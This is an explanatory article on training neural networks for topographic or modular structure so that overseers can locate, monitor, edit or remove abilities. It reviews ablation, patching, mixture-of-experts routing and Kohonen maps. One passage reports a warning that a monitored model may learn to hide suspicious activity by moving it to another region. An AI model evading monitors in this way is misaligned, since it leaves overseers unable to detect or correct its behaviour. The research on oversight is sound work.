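# Training neural networks for topographic or modular organization as an aid to oversight

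## What topographic and modular organization are, and why overseers might want them

An artificial neural network is a large collection of simple computing elements, called units or neurons, that pass numbers to one another. Ordinary training determines what each unit responds to, but not where in the network a particular ability forms. Topographic and modular training are two ways to influence where abilities form. Topographic methods arrange the units on a sheet so that similar ones are next to each other, while modular methods split the network into groups that do separate work. Much of this research began as an attempt to model the brain. It is relevant to AI safety because it could help with oversight, which here means what people do to check and correct a model. If a dangerous skill were in a known part of the network, an inspector could monitor that part, alter it or remove it.

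### Why position means nothing in an ordinary layer

A single unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in a comparison of the study of brains and of artificial networks, point out that this is much simpler than the chemistry of a real neuron. The multipliers are called weights. Each connection has one, and large models have billions. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous one as its inputs. To train the network, a computer runs it on an example, measures the error with a quantity called the loss, and calculates how a small change to each weight would raise or lower the loss. The list of these sensitivities is called the gradient. The computer then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the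 next example.

None of this refers to a unit's position. Writing out a layer with $N$ hidden units shows why:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\sigma(w_j^{\top}x+b_j)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $w_j$ holds the incoming weights of unit $j$, $b_j$ is a constant offset, $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function and $a_j$ holds the outgoing weights. The index $j$ only numbers the terms of a sum, so their order doesn't matter. If units 3 and 700 swap places and each keeps its own weights, the output stays the same for every input. This property is usually called permutation symmetry, and *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states it in this form. Even ten units have 3,628,800 interchangeable orderings. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) says that hidden units have "no canonical ordering", but it also notes that scrambling the positions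 inside a filter does change the behaviour of a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image. The filters themselves can still be put in any order.

This makes inspection harder. An inspector who established, through painstaking work, that unit 4,012 responds to chemical formulas could infer nothing from that about unit 4,013. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports that units selective for faces, scenes or speech were scattered across the sheet in a model trained without any spatial objective, whereas they formed large contiguous clusters in its topographic counterpart.

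In parts of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the individual units are as arbitrary as their order. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying model internals, distinguishes two cases. In the blocks that apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, the individual unit is at least a meaningful object, even if its place in the order is not. In the residual stream, the shared channel that every layer reads from and writes to, no operation singles out individual units, so one could rotate the whole space, mixing every coordinate with every other, and adjust the surrounding weights so that the model computes the same thing.

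Because the neurons in a layer can be reordered without changing what the network computes, they can also be sorted after training. *How Language Models Make Analogies* (2026) sorts the neurons in each layer of trained language models by whether they respond mostly to language, to topic or to abstract pattern, which yields an orderly map. Since such a map is easy to produce by sorting, training for topography has to do more, by changing what the units respond to or how they connect.

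### Superposition, circuits and two experiments

A single unit in a neural network often has several meanings. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties of the input that it tracks) than it has dimensions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that single units therefore respond to several features. If each unit had only one meaning, the arrangement of units would matter less, because a list could replace a map.

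*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colours and two units. The colours are arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart: red at $(1, 0)$, green at $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and blue at $(-0.5, -0.87)$. A later unit that detects green measures how far the activity points along green's arrow. It gets 1 for green and $-0.5$ for red or blue, and a nonlinear function removes the interference by turning negative numbers into zero. The scheme works well as long as the colours seldom appear together. But neither of the two original units represents green alone, so switching one off can't delete just green. Switching off the second makes green and blue identical, while switching off the first removes red and leaves green.

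A unit is monosemantic to the degree that it responds to only one concept. Barez and colleagues add that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and that units with several meanings can arise even in networks with more than enough capacity. A topographic map does not by itself make units more monosemantic. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) reports this result in its title.

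A circuit is the subset of units and connections that carries out a given behaviour. In one well-studied case, the model reads the sequence A B C A B and must predict C. One component copies information about each item to the position after it, so C's position contains information about the first B. A later component, working at the second B, finds that information and retrieves C. Circuits in large models are seldom this tidy. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, with the rest depending on other parts of the model.

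Two experiments test whether a component affects what a model does. In ablation, the experimenter switches the component off, usually by setting its output to zero, and checks what the model does worse. In activation patching, the experimenter records the outputs of chosen units (their activations) while the model processes one input, then pastes them into a run on a different input. If the model's answer follows the pasted values, they were sufficient to change it. They may not have been necessary, as He and colleagues caution, because another route might have the same effect. Observing that certain units are active during a task establishes only a correlation.

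The survey by Barez and colleagues defines two scores for these experiments. Necessity is the fraction of performance lost by ablating the chosen units, and specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. Suppose a model scores 80 on chemistry and 80 on history, and ablating fifty units leaves it with 20 and 76. Necessity for chemistry is $1 - 20/80 = 0.75$, and specificity is $60/(60+4)$, or about 0.94. Barez and colleagues also call for the same measurement on random sets of equal size. If ablating fifty random units brings both scores down to 70, necessity is 0.125 and specificity is 0.5, so the chosen fifty matter more to chemistry than random units do. If random units did as much harm to chemistry as the chosen ones, the experiment would show little about where the model handles chemistry.

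### Maps and modules

Topographic organization means that units with similar responses lie near each other on a defined sheet or grid. Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch (2025) measure it in *Topoformer*, a language model with a spatial layout built into its attention layers, by relating the correlation between two units' responses to the distance between the units.

A network is structurally modular when its connections are dense within groups of units and sparse between them. The usual measure, $Q$, compares this clustering with that of a randomly connected graph. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) gives $Q=(1-p)/2(1+p)$ for two equal, densely wired modules joined by a fraction $p$ of the possible cross-connections. $Q$ is 0 when the modules are fully joined and 0.5 when there are no connections between them.

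A network is functionally modular if removing one part impairs one function and leaves the others working. The standard of proof, double dissociation, comes from neurology. Damage to part A must impair function X and spare function Y, while damage to part B must impair Y and spare X. Showing only the first effect is weaker evidence, because X and Y may share the same machinery and X may be more fragile.

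A network can have a smooth map without modules, or modules without a map. Suppose twelve units in a row respond to a tilted line, each preferring an angle 15 degrees greater than the one before. The map is perfectly smooth, but the network uses all twelve units to judge both whether the line is steep and which way it leans, so no stretch of the row serves only one judgement. Removing the units for 30 to 60 degrees impairs both judgements for lines in that range. A second network reads a digit with its odd-numbered units and a letter with its even-numbered ones, with no connections between the two sets. It is modular, because ablating either set impairs only that set's task (a perfect double dissociation), but it has no map, because every unit's neighbours do a different job from its own.

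The digit-and-letter network is easier to fix than the other one. Because of permutation symmetry, its units can be renumbered into two solid blocks without changing what the network computes. No renumbering will separate steepness from lean in the other network. Separability is therefore the harder property to obtain for oversight, and position is useful mainly because it lets people know where to look without a new search.

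Real systems resemble both examples. The map in *Topoformer* is smooth, and its units show significant preferences between, for example, sentences about animate and inanimate things. But Binhuraib and colleagues found that the average activity patterns for the two kinds of sentence were highly similar, and one would expect separate parts to produce more distinct patterns. In the mouse visual cortex, cells with different preferences are intermingled, but *Visual cortical areas of the mouse* reports that they still form partly distinct subnetworks with selective connections.

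Functions can be separable without occupying separate units. For example, if one function uses the sum of two units' activities and another uses the difference, each unit serves both functions, but an experimenter can erase the sum and leave the difference intact. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) therefore distinguish modularity of units from modularity that appears only after a rotation or some other linear change of coordinates, and they find the second kind in several ordinary networks.

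Sparse connections between two groups of units do not guarantee a division of labour. Béna and Goodman showed this in one toy network made of two modules of 25 units. They gave each module its own image of a digit and set a task that required the modules to exchange roughly one bit, namely whether the other digit was odd or even. Even with $Q$ above 0.4, meaning that fewer than about one in nine of the possible cross-connections existed, the modules specialized only weakly. Specialization rose sharply only as $Q$ approached its maximum.

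### The biological precedent

Much of the inspiration comes from the cortex. In primates and cats, neurons in the primary visual area form smooth maps of preferred line orientation, while rodents have a salt-and-pepper layout with some clustering at very fine scale (*Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics*). The leading account of such maps, described in *Changing Human Visual Field Organization from Early Visual to Extra-Occipital Cortex*, is that they keep wiring short by placing neurons that must combine information close together. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits* notes that, in its model of cortex, any spatial arrangement that preserves the connections would process information in the same way, which closely parallels permutation symmetry. A map therefore needs some other reason to exist, and shorter wiring is a plausible one.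 Ordinary training does not penalize long connections, so anyone who wants a map in an artificial network has to add that pressure deliberately. Whether cortical maps do anything beyond shortening wiring is unsettled, and Swindale and Goodhill (2022), in *Cortical Maps*, list among the open questions whether they might be by-products with no real function.

### Three jobs for an overseer, and how to test them

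Monitoring means watching a model while it runs and raising an alarm when something is wrong. If a function's location is known, the alarm could read that region instead of the whole network. To show that the structure helps, researchers would need a regional alarm that catches kinds of misbehaviour not used in building it, with a tolerable rate of false alarms, and that does so better than a detector trained on an ordinary model's full activations. It should also beat a monitor that reads only what the model writes, which is harder than it sounds. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which tools for reading activations gave automated investigators no advantage over transcripts alone in predicting a model's behaviour. They also warn that a monitored model may learn to hide suspicious activity, which in a mapped network could mean carrying it out in another region.

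Editing means changing a particular fact or habit in a network. A good edit holds when someone rewords the question, carries over to related questions, and leaves unrelated answers unchanged. Structure helps editing if the same edit does these things better in the structured network than in an ordinary one. Even editing a mechanism that experiments have confirmed as causal may not give reliable control over the behaviour. One reason is self-repair, in which other components compensate for the change.

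Whether a function has been located can be tested fairly cleanly. The inspector names the region beforehand, and ablating it must damage the function far more than ablating random regions of the same size. Showing that the function has been removed requires more. The ability must be gone, the rest of the model must perform as before, and the ability must stay gone when someone tries to train it back in. Many methods only suppress it. The natural comparison is a model that was never trained on the material. Barez and colleagues describe one such case, in which developers filtered biological-threat material from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models withstood 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such material.

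All of these tests need a control network trained on the same data with the same amount of computation, but without the imposed structure. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the structure helped or the function was easy to find anyway, or how much the structure reduced general ability.

### The chain that has to hold

The hope behind structured training depends on four conditions: the function is separable from the rest of what the model does, training puts it in one place, it stays there, and acting on that place changes little else. Evidence for one condition is weak evidence for the others. For example, a clear cluster on a map is evidence about placement, and an ablation that removes the function and little else in a freshly trained model doesn't show where the function will be after another month of training.

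How easily abilities can be separated depends partly on the subject matter. Herbert Simon argued, as He and colleagues recount, that complex systems adapt well when they consist of loosely connected parts, because one part can change without disturbing the rest. But not every pair of abilities can be separated so easily. When Béna and Goodman made the two digits in their task likely to match, specialization did not appear, because knowing one digit already revealed much about the other. Dual-use knowledge, which has both legitimate and harmful uses, may pose the same difficulty, since much of the virology that helps someone design a vaccine would also help someone design a weapon.

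Designers can influence where functions are placed in a network by building modules into the architecture or adding constraints that encourage modules to form during learning. Gradient routing is more direct because it lets chosen data update only chosen parameters. Limiting resources can also help. In a two-module network, specialization increased when the modules had few units or few connections between them, though the size of the effect depended on the architecture.

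Persistence can fail on several timescales. Later training may rebuild a function somewhere else, and a backup pathway may take over a function that an ablation seemed to have removed. The division of labour between modules can shift even within a single run. Béna and Goodman measured specialization at each step of their network's processing and found that it changed with when inputs arrived and when modules communicated.

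The last condition, that acting on the region changes little else, can fail even when the map is accurate. A region may contain all of the model's knowledge of a forbidden subject but also some of its knowledge of a dozen harmless ones, which makes the specificity score poor.

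## How modular are models trained in the ordinary way?

An ordinary network already has some division of labour, and any method that imposes structure during training has to improve on it. If researchers could find the units an ordinary model uses for chemistry and switch them off without harming its other abilities, there would be little reason to impose structure during training. Researchers have looked for this division in single neurons, in directions that run across many neurons, in the experts of mixture-of-experts models, and in features that a second network extracts. They find a good deal of separation, though the amount depends on how many neurons they count and how they switch them off. Others measure how strongly a network's weights cluster, a property that some training penalties try to increase.

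### Forty-six tasks in six language models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that language models use for 46 tasks in four domains. Eight tasks test language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Twenty test formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and short programs), nine test reasoning about physical objects, and nine test reasoning about people's feelings, beliefs and social roles. Different networks of brain regions support these four domains in humans, and the researchers wanted to know whether language models have a similar division. They studied six openly available models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, none of them trained to be modular.

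Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, and the detail changes the right answer. "The keys on the table" calls for "are", while "The key on the table" calls for "is". Activation patching could test each neuron's role, but it would take a separate run for every neuron, and the smallest of these models has 1.3 million of them. Han and colleagues therefore used attribution patching, which estimates the effect for all neurons at once. It gives neuron $i$ the score

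$$s_i=(z_i^{\text{original}}-z_i^{\text{alternative}})\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation on each prompt and $L$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the wrong one. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and raising it by one unit raises $L$ by 0.2. Its score is $2\times0.2=0.4$. A neuron that jumps from 0 to 10 but has no influence on the verb scores zero. The estimate treats the model's response as a straight line, so it can be wrong where the response curves sharply. It also covers only the last position of the prompt, so a neuron that does its work on an earlier word escapes the count.

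For each task, the researchers listed the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between each pair of tasks by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For lists of 2,000 neurons, that is about 460 and 120 shared neurons, respectively. Two random lists would share about two, so even a grammar task and a physics task share many more neurons than chance would produce. Still, a clustering program given only the overlaps sorted the tasks into groups close to the four domains.

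Han and colleagues tested whether the tasks cluster only because physics prompts mention objects and social prompts mention people. When they clustered the tasks by the wording and meaning of their prompts instead, the result matched the four domains much less closely. They also ran the procedure on GPT-2, a small 2019 model that can do the language tasks but fails nearly all the reasoning ones. Clustering based on its neurons separated language from the other domains but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Since the prompts were the same, this suggests that the division comes from doing the tasks.

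In the ablation experiment, the researchers tested whether the neurons for one task matter to a different one. While the model worked on a target task, they replaced the values of a source task's top neurons with those neurons' values on the target's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

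| Domain of the ablated neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in that domain (points) | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Of the four differences, all but the one for social reasoning are statistically significant, and language comes close to a double dissociation from the other domains.

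These numbers overstate how much of an ability can be removed by silencing the neurons. Swapping in a value from the alternative prompt also pushes the model towards the wrong answer, because a neuron that should carry "plural" now carries "singular". When Han and colleagues instead set the same neurons to zero in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, the loss in formal reasoning fell from 32.9 points to 6.2, and the loss in physical reasoning from 14.9 to 3.7. The damage was still selective, but most of the ability remained.

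Ablating more neurons does more damage, and a larger share of that damage falls outside the targeted domain. In Qwen2.5-32B, swapping the top 0.1% of neurons lowered performance by 18.3 points within a domain and 2.0 points outside it, while swapping the top 5% lowered it by 43.0 points within and 16.6 outside. The specificity score of Barez and colleagues falls from 0.90 to 0.72 as a result. Similarly, the neuron lists for tasks in one domain overlap 4.3 times as much as those for tasks in different domains when the lists hold the top 0.1% of neurons, but only 1.4 times as much when they hold the top 5%. Each domain therefore seems to have a small core of fairly dedicated neurons and a much larger set around it that serves several domains.

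The domains also share layers. Apart from language neurons, which are also common in the early layers, all four kinds sit mostly in the middle and late layers, so an inspector would have a list of neuron numbers but no distinct region to examine.

### When two functions share every neuron

A search for dedicated neurons misses functions that come apart only after a change of coordinates. Saha and colleagues make this precise with three levels of modularity. They take the activations $h$ of a layer, apply a matrix $Q$, and divide the result into three blocks:

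$$Qh=[\,z_A,\;z_B,\;z_{\text{rest}}\,]$$

The block $z_A$ should serve function A, $z_B$ should serve function B, and $z_{\text{rest}}$ holds the rest. At the unit level, $Q$ may only reorder the neurons, so each function needs its own neurons. At the orthogonal level, $Q$ may also rotate the space. At the linear level, $Q$ may be any invertible matrix, within a limit on how much it stretches some directions relative to others. Each family of matrices contains the one before, so a network that is modular at the unit level is modular at all three, but a network can be modular only at the linear level.

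Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Suppose a network keeps track of the strength of motion in a scene, $a$, and the strength of colour, $b$, and stores both across two neurons:

$$u_1=0.8a-0.6b,\qquad u_2=0.6a+0.8b$$

This is a rotation by about 37 degrees. With $a=10$ and $b=5$, the neurons have the values $u_1=5$ and $u_2=10$. A later layer can recover both quantities exactly, because $0.8u_1+0.6u_2=10$ and $-0.6u_1+0.8u_2=5$.

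If the first neuron is ablated, the later layer reads 6 for motion and 8 for colour. If the second is ablated instead, it reads 4 and $-3$. All four values are wrong. Motion and colour would therefore seem inseparable to anyone who tested the neurons one at a time, but an experimenter who knows the rotation can remove colour alone by undoing the rotation, setting the colour coordinate to zero and rotating back. This changes both neurons, to 8 and 6, and the later layer then reads exactly 10 for motion and 0 for colour.

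A rotation preserves angles, so it can put two functions on separate axes only if their directions are already perpendicular. If motion lies along $(1,0)$ and colour along $(0.6,0.8)$, no rotation can do this, but a matrix that also shears the space can. The limit on stretching matters because, without it, a matrix could separate even two nearly parallel directions, but it would greatly magnify small errors.

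Saha and colleagues tested the idea by ablation in recurrent networks of 256 units, which process an input step by step. Their index is the smaller of the two intended accuracy losses minus the larger of the two unintended ones. If erasing A's block lowers accuracy on A by 50 points and on B by 5, while erasing B's block lowers accuracy on B by 40 points and on A by 10, the index is $0.40-0.10=0.30$. They count negative values as zero, and a perfect double dissociation would approach 1.

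| Network and pair of tasks | Units | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven tasks, softplus units; two unrelated tasks | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Eleven tasks, tanh units; the same two tasks | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Motion or colour judgement, tanh units | near 0 | near 0 | 0.28 |

When the nonlinear function inside each unit was softplus, the network used largely separate units for the two tasks. With tanh, it learned the tasks equally well but mixed them across its units, although a rotation separated them. A seemingly minor design choice can therefore determine whether a task has its own units.

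A flexible enough matrix might create a separation that the network never had, but several controls suggest that this did not happen. In a repeat of the test on the motion-and-colour networks, the learned matrices had an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.001 for random matrices with the same amount of stretching and 0.01 for matrices fitted to shuffled answers. The method also found little separation where little was expected, in a pair of tasks that required the same comparison of two stimuli, once directly and once with a delay between them. The best index for that pair was 0.05. Functions that share their machinery were not separated at any level, which is discouraging for attempts to isolate dual-use knowledge.

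In the motion-and-colour networks, a single direction accounted for about 77% of the variance in motion strength, but erasing it changed the network's accuracy by less than half a point. Impairing the judgement required erasing a block of about 15 dimensions. A detector used for monitoring may therefore read information accurately from a direction that the network hardly uses.

The evidence is weaker for language and vision models. Saha and colleagues trained matrices to separate grammar from meaning in language models, and content from artistic style in vision models. They then checked whether the nearest neighbours of a sentence or picture in each block shared the property that block was meant to capture. In one vision model, neighbours in the style block shared the picture's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content block. The ratio was only 1.1 when the units were just reordered.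 These results are good signs that the blocks hold separate information, but nobody erased a block to see whether the model lost the corresponding ability. Saha and colleagues name that as the next step.

### Models with parts: how a router works

A mixture-of-experts model has parts by design. In most layers of an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same large block of neurons. A mixture-of-experts layer has several smaller blocks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, write the output of such a layer as

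$$y=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{Top-}k}G(x)_i\,E_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the token's current representation, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $G(x)_i$ is the weight the router gives to that expert. The router is small. It multiplies $x$ by a learned matrix to get one score per expert, keeps the $k$ highest scores and converts them into weights. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, has 32 layers with eight experts each, and its $k$ is 2. If experts 3 and 6 have the highest scores for a token, at 2.0 and 1.0, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the other six experts do not run for that token. The choice of experts may change from one token to the next and, for the same token, from one layer to the next.

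Mixture-of-experts models are attractive because they can have many parameters and use only a few of them at a time. Ordinary training adjusts the router only to predict text better and, usually, to keep all the experts in use, so the experts need not specialize in subjects such as chemistry or law. Some researchers use a different training procedure to build experts for a particular kind of knowledge, so that they can remove those experts later.

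Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, asked whether Mixtral routes harmful prompts to different experts than benign ones. He recorded which experts the router chose for ten prompts of each kind, across all 256 combinations of layer and expert. By his thresholds, 216 combinations were used about equally for both kinds, 22 were used more for benign prompts, and 18 were used more for harmful ones. When he scored experts by how sensitive the model's loss was to their part of the router, 245 of the 256 were shared. Routing for harmful prompts was also spread across many experts. It took 174 combinations to account for 80% of it, compared with 176 for benign prompts and 205 if all combinations were used equally.

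This was a small course project. Siddiky picked the thresholds by inspecting the data, and ten prompts per group are too few to trust the lists of experts that lean towards one group. The broad overlap is easier to believe. Switching off a few of the experts used more for benign prompts made the model refuse harmful requests somewhat less often, so the experts have some effect on refusal, though no small set controls it.

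### Busy experts and specialized experts

Keeping every expert busy can make a model look more organized than it is. Developers commonly add a load-balancing loss, which penalizes a router for sending most tokens to a few experts. A router that assigned tokens at random would satisfy this loss, but its experts would all learn the same mixture of everything. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Routing in Gradient Space*, measured specialization in small experts trained inside two otherwise frozen language models on mixtures of five to eight text-classification tasks. For each expert, they calculated purity, the share of its gradients (by size) that came from its dominant task.

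Without any balancing, purity was 0.44 and about half of the experts carried a reasonable load. Two load-balancing losses raised that share to roughly three quarters but left purity at 0.44. Li and colleagues then trained the router to group examples whose gradients point in similar directions, so that each expert receives compatible updates. Purity rose to 0.56, and accuracy was about one percentage point higher than with the plain router. More than two fifths of the gradient in a typical expert still came from tasks other than its main one. These experiments cover only fine-tuning for classification, and routers trained during full-scale pretraining might behave differently.

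Researchers disagree about how far experts specialize in ordinary pretrained models. Wang and colleagues sorted a large multiple-choice exam into nine subject areas, such as physics, law and the humanities, and listed the experts used most in each area in three models. The lists were nearly the same across areas, with an average overlap of about 0.87, where 1 means identical. They call the recurring group a "standing committee" and think that it handles sentence structure and general reasoning, while less busy experts supply specialist knowledge. Part of this overlap may arise because every question has the same format and the researchers by default recorded the router's choice at the last token, where questions on different subjects look most alike.

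*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) takes a middle position, describing experts as specialists in narrow operations, such as one in the model OLMoE that responds to patent and legal citations. The degree of specialization differs between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared routing for Hebrew and English text and found that 73.4% of the experts in a Nemotron model and 43.8% of those in a Qwen model served both languages about equally.

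Much of the disagreement goes away if one looks inside the experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked the individual neurons of six models by the size of their contribution, which depends on the neuron's activation, the weight the router gave to its expert, and the strength of its outgoing connections. They did this for chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and computer code, and kept the top 6.25% of neurons for each. Two separate samples from the same domain picked out 58–74% of the same neurons. Samples from different domains shared 15–24%, and random choice would give about 6%. (These figures should not be set beside those of Han and colleagues, who compared different tasks within a domain and divided by the neurons on either list.)

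Each domain's neurons are concentrated in a minority of experts, but those experts also serve other domains. Zhou and colleagues found that between 13% and 23% of the experts held 66–83% of the neurons that appeared on only one domain's list. The router tended to send each domain's text to the experts that were rich in that domain's neurons. Routing therefore follows subject matter to some extent, but the experts don't separate subjects well enough for someone to remove just one, since deleting the medical experts would also delete a good deal of mathematics and code.

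The neurons identified depended on format as well as subject. When Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with free-form writing on the same content, the two lists shared only about 35% of their neurons. An overseer who used exam questions to locate a dangerous skill might therefore miss many of the neurons the model uses to write instructions.

The results on persistence are more encouraging. During pretraining, the ranking of neurons kept shifting from one saved version of the model to the next, even though the ranking of whole experts looked stable. During post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, the neuron rankings barely moved, and those from successive versions correlated at about 0.997. A list of neurons made after pretraining could therefore remain useful for some time, at least if nobody is trying to rearrange the neurons.

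### Networks of features in Gemma 3

In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin treated features, rather than neurons, as the basic parts of two small versions of Google's open model Gemma 3, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. They extracted the features with transcoders, auxiliary networks that each learn to imitate one layer of a model using a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each layer yielded 16,384 features. The researchers ran a million tokens of educational web text through the models and linked features that tended to be active together.

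The resulting networks have communities of closely linked features, and also hubs, which are features with many links. Deng and Jin report that these and two other properties of cortical networks appear in both models at similar values, and that many of the communities have a recognizable meaning. Their evidence is about which features occur together, and a community could form simply because certain topics tend to come up in the same documents. They report no ablation. Hubs would be hard to remove cleanly in any case, because they are linked to so many other features.

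*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* groups features that are active together on a handful of prompts, then intervenes on those groups. Some groups stand for a concept, such as a particular country, and others for a relation, such as "capital city of". Ablating a group changed the model's answers in predictable ways, and amplifying one made the model answer as if the question had been about something else. Combining a country group with a relation group produced the answer for that country and relation. This is good evidence that, for simple factual questions, some groups of features have a causal role in the model's answers.

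### What an overseer could do without changing the training

With access to a model's weights and a few hundred well-matched pairs of prompts, an overseer can already make a useful list of the neurons behind a broad ability. This takes little compute compared with training. Finding the pairs is harder, because someone has to know what to look for and be able to elicit it. If a hidden function appeared only under conditions nobody had guessed, there would be no pairs for it, and neither attribution patching nor the matrices of Saha and colleagues could be used to look for it.

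Recording the router's choices in a mixture-of-experts model adds almost no overhead to monitoring. Siddiky's results suggest that these choices alone would only weakly indicate harmful requests, though a detector that combined many slight differences might do better than one that checked only the most frequently used experts. Reading a block of directions is more promising, but so far the evidence that such blocks are separate in large models comes from retrieval tests.

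Ordinary training falls shortest when the goal is to edit or remove an ability. Zeroing the dedicated core of an ability leaves most of the ability in place, and ablating enough neurons to cripple it also harms other abilities. None of these experiments tried to train a lost ability back in. Qwen2.5-32B lost 43 points on the target domain and about 17 elsewhere, which is a rough baseline for methods that impose structure during training. Those domains were as far apart as grammar and arithmetic, whereas the separations that matter most for safety are likely to be between closely related domains.

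## Self-organizing maps, from Kohonen to deep networks

Han and colleagues could list the neurons that an ordinary language model uses for arithmetic, but the positions of those neurons in their layers mean nothing. The self-organizing map is an early and influential method for making position meaningful. *Self-Organized Formation of Topologically Correct Feature Maps* (Kohonen, 1982) showed in computer simulations that a sheet of simple units with random starting weights can organize itself so that neighbouring units respond to similar inputs. Some researchers have since fitted these maps to trained deep networks to chart what the networks have learned. Others have applied Kohonen's rule during training, which changes what the network learns and has usually made it less accurate.

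### Kohonen's algorithm

Each unit has a fixed place on a grid and one weight for each number in the input. Its weights therefore describe a point in the space of possible inputs, and the unit responds best to inputs near that point. Training changes the weights but never the places. The textbook chapter *Kohonen's Network Model* describes the procedure in four steps:

1. Give every unit starting weights, at random if nothing is known about the data.
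2. Draw an input $v$ from the data.
3. Find the unit whose weights are closest to $v$. This is the best-matching unit, or winner.
4. Move the weights of the winner and its grid neighbours towards $v$, then go back to step 2.

If $s$ is the winner, every unit $r$ changes its weights $w_r$ according to

$$w_r^{\text{new}}=w_r^{\text{old}}+\varepsilon\,h_{rs}\,(v-w_r^{\text{old}}),\qquad h_{rs}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{rs}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

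Here $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate, $d_{rs}$ is the distance between the two units on the grid, and $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood. The factor $h_{rs}$ is 1 for the winner and falls towards zero for distant units.

Suppose three units are arranged in a line with weights 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the input is 0.8, the learning rate is 0.5 and the neighborhood width is 1. The third unit wins because its weight is closest to the input, at a distance of 0.1.

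| Unit | Old weight | Distance from winner | $h$ | Change | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.135 | $0.5\times0.135\times0.7=0.047$ | 0.147 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.607 | $0.5\times0.607\times0.3=0.091$ | 0.591 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | $0.5\times1\times(-0.1)=-0.05$ | 0.85 |

The winner moves half of the way to the input, the middle unit about 30% and the far unit about 7%. These shares depend only on each unit's place in the line. Without the pull on neighbours, the units would still spread out over the data, but in no particular order.

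The learning rate and the neighbourhood width both shrink during training. A wide neighbourhood puts the whole grid into rough order, and a narrow one then lets single units specialize. With a rate of 0.1 and a width of 0.5, the same input would change the three original weights to 0.100, 0.504 and 0.89, so the units other than the winner would barely move. If the rate and width shrink too quickly, the weights stop changing before the map is in order. Kohonen also found that when the neighbourhood reached too far, all the units ended up with the same weights, and when it was too small, the weights could bunch into a ring instead of spreading over the data.

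### What a map preserves and what it loses

In a successful map, units next to each other on the grid respond to similar inputs, but distances on the grid are not to scale. In one simulation in *Kohonen's Network Model*, a grid of 1,600 units received signals from two microphones while a sound source moved around in front of them. After 40,000 sounds, each unit responded to its own small patch of the area, and neighbouring units had neighbouring patches. When the source was three times as likely to sound inside a certain circle, many more units came to represent that circle. Kohonen likewise found that the share of a map given to a kind of input grows roughly in proportion to how often that input occurs.

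Folds appear when the data have more dimensions than the grid. *Kohonen's Network Model* illustrates this with a chain of units trained on points scattered evenly over a square. After 200 steps the chain has bent into a U, and after 100,000 it winds back and forth through the whole square. Neighbours on the chain still respond to nearby points, but two nearby points can belong to units far apart on the chain, for example when they lie on different arms of the U. A layer of a deep network has hundreds or thousands of dimensions and a map usually has two, so some folding is hard to avoid. An inspector who found one patch of units for a dangerous subject and searched only around it could therefore miss a second patch elsewhere.

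The result also depends on the starting weights. In the three-unit example, the order 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 would have worked as well as the reverse. In one of Kohonen's experiments, ten units learned to respond to tones of different frequencies. One run arranged them from low to high, apart from a misplaced unit at the end, and another arranged them from high to low. A square map has eight equally likely orientations, counting rotations and mirror images. Kohonen suggested choosing one by fixing the weights of a few units in advance, as "seeds".

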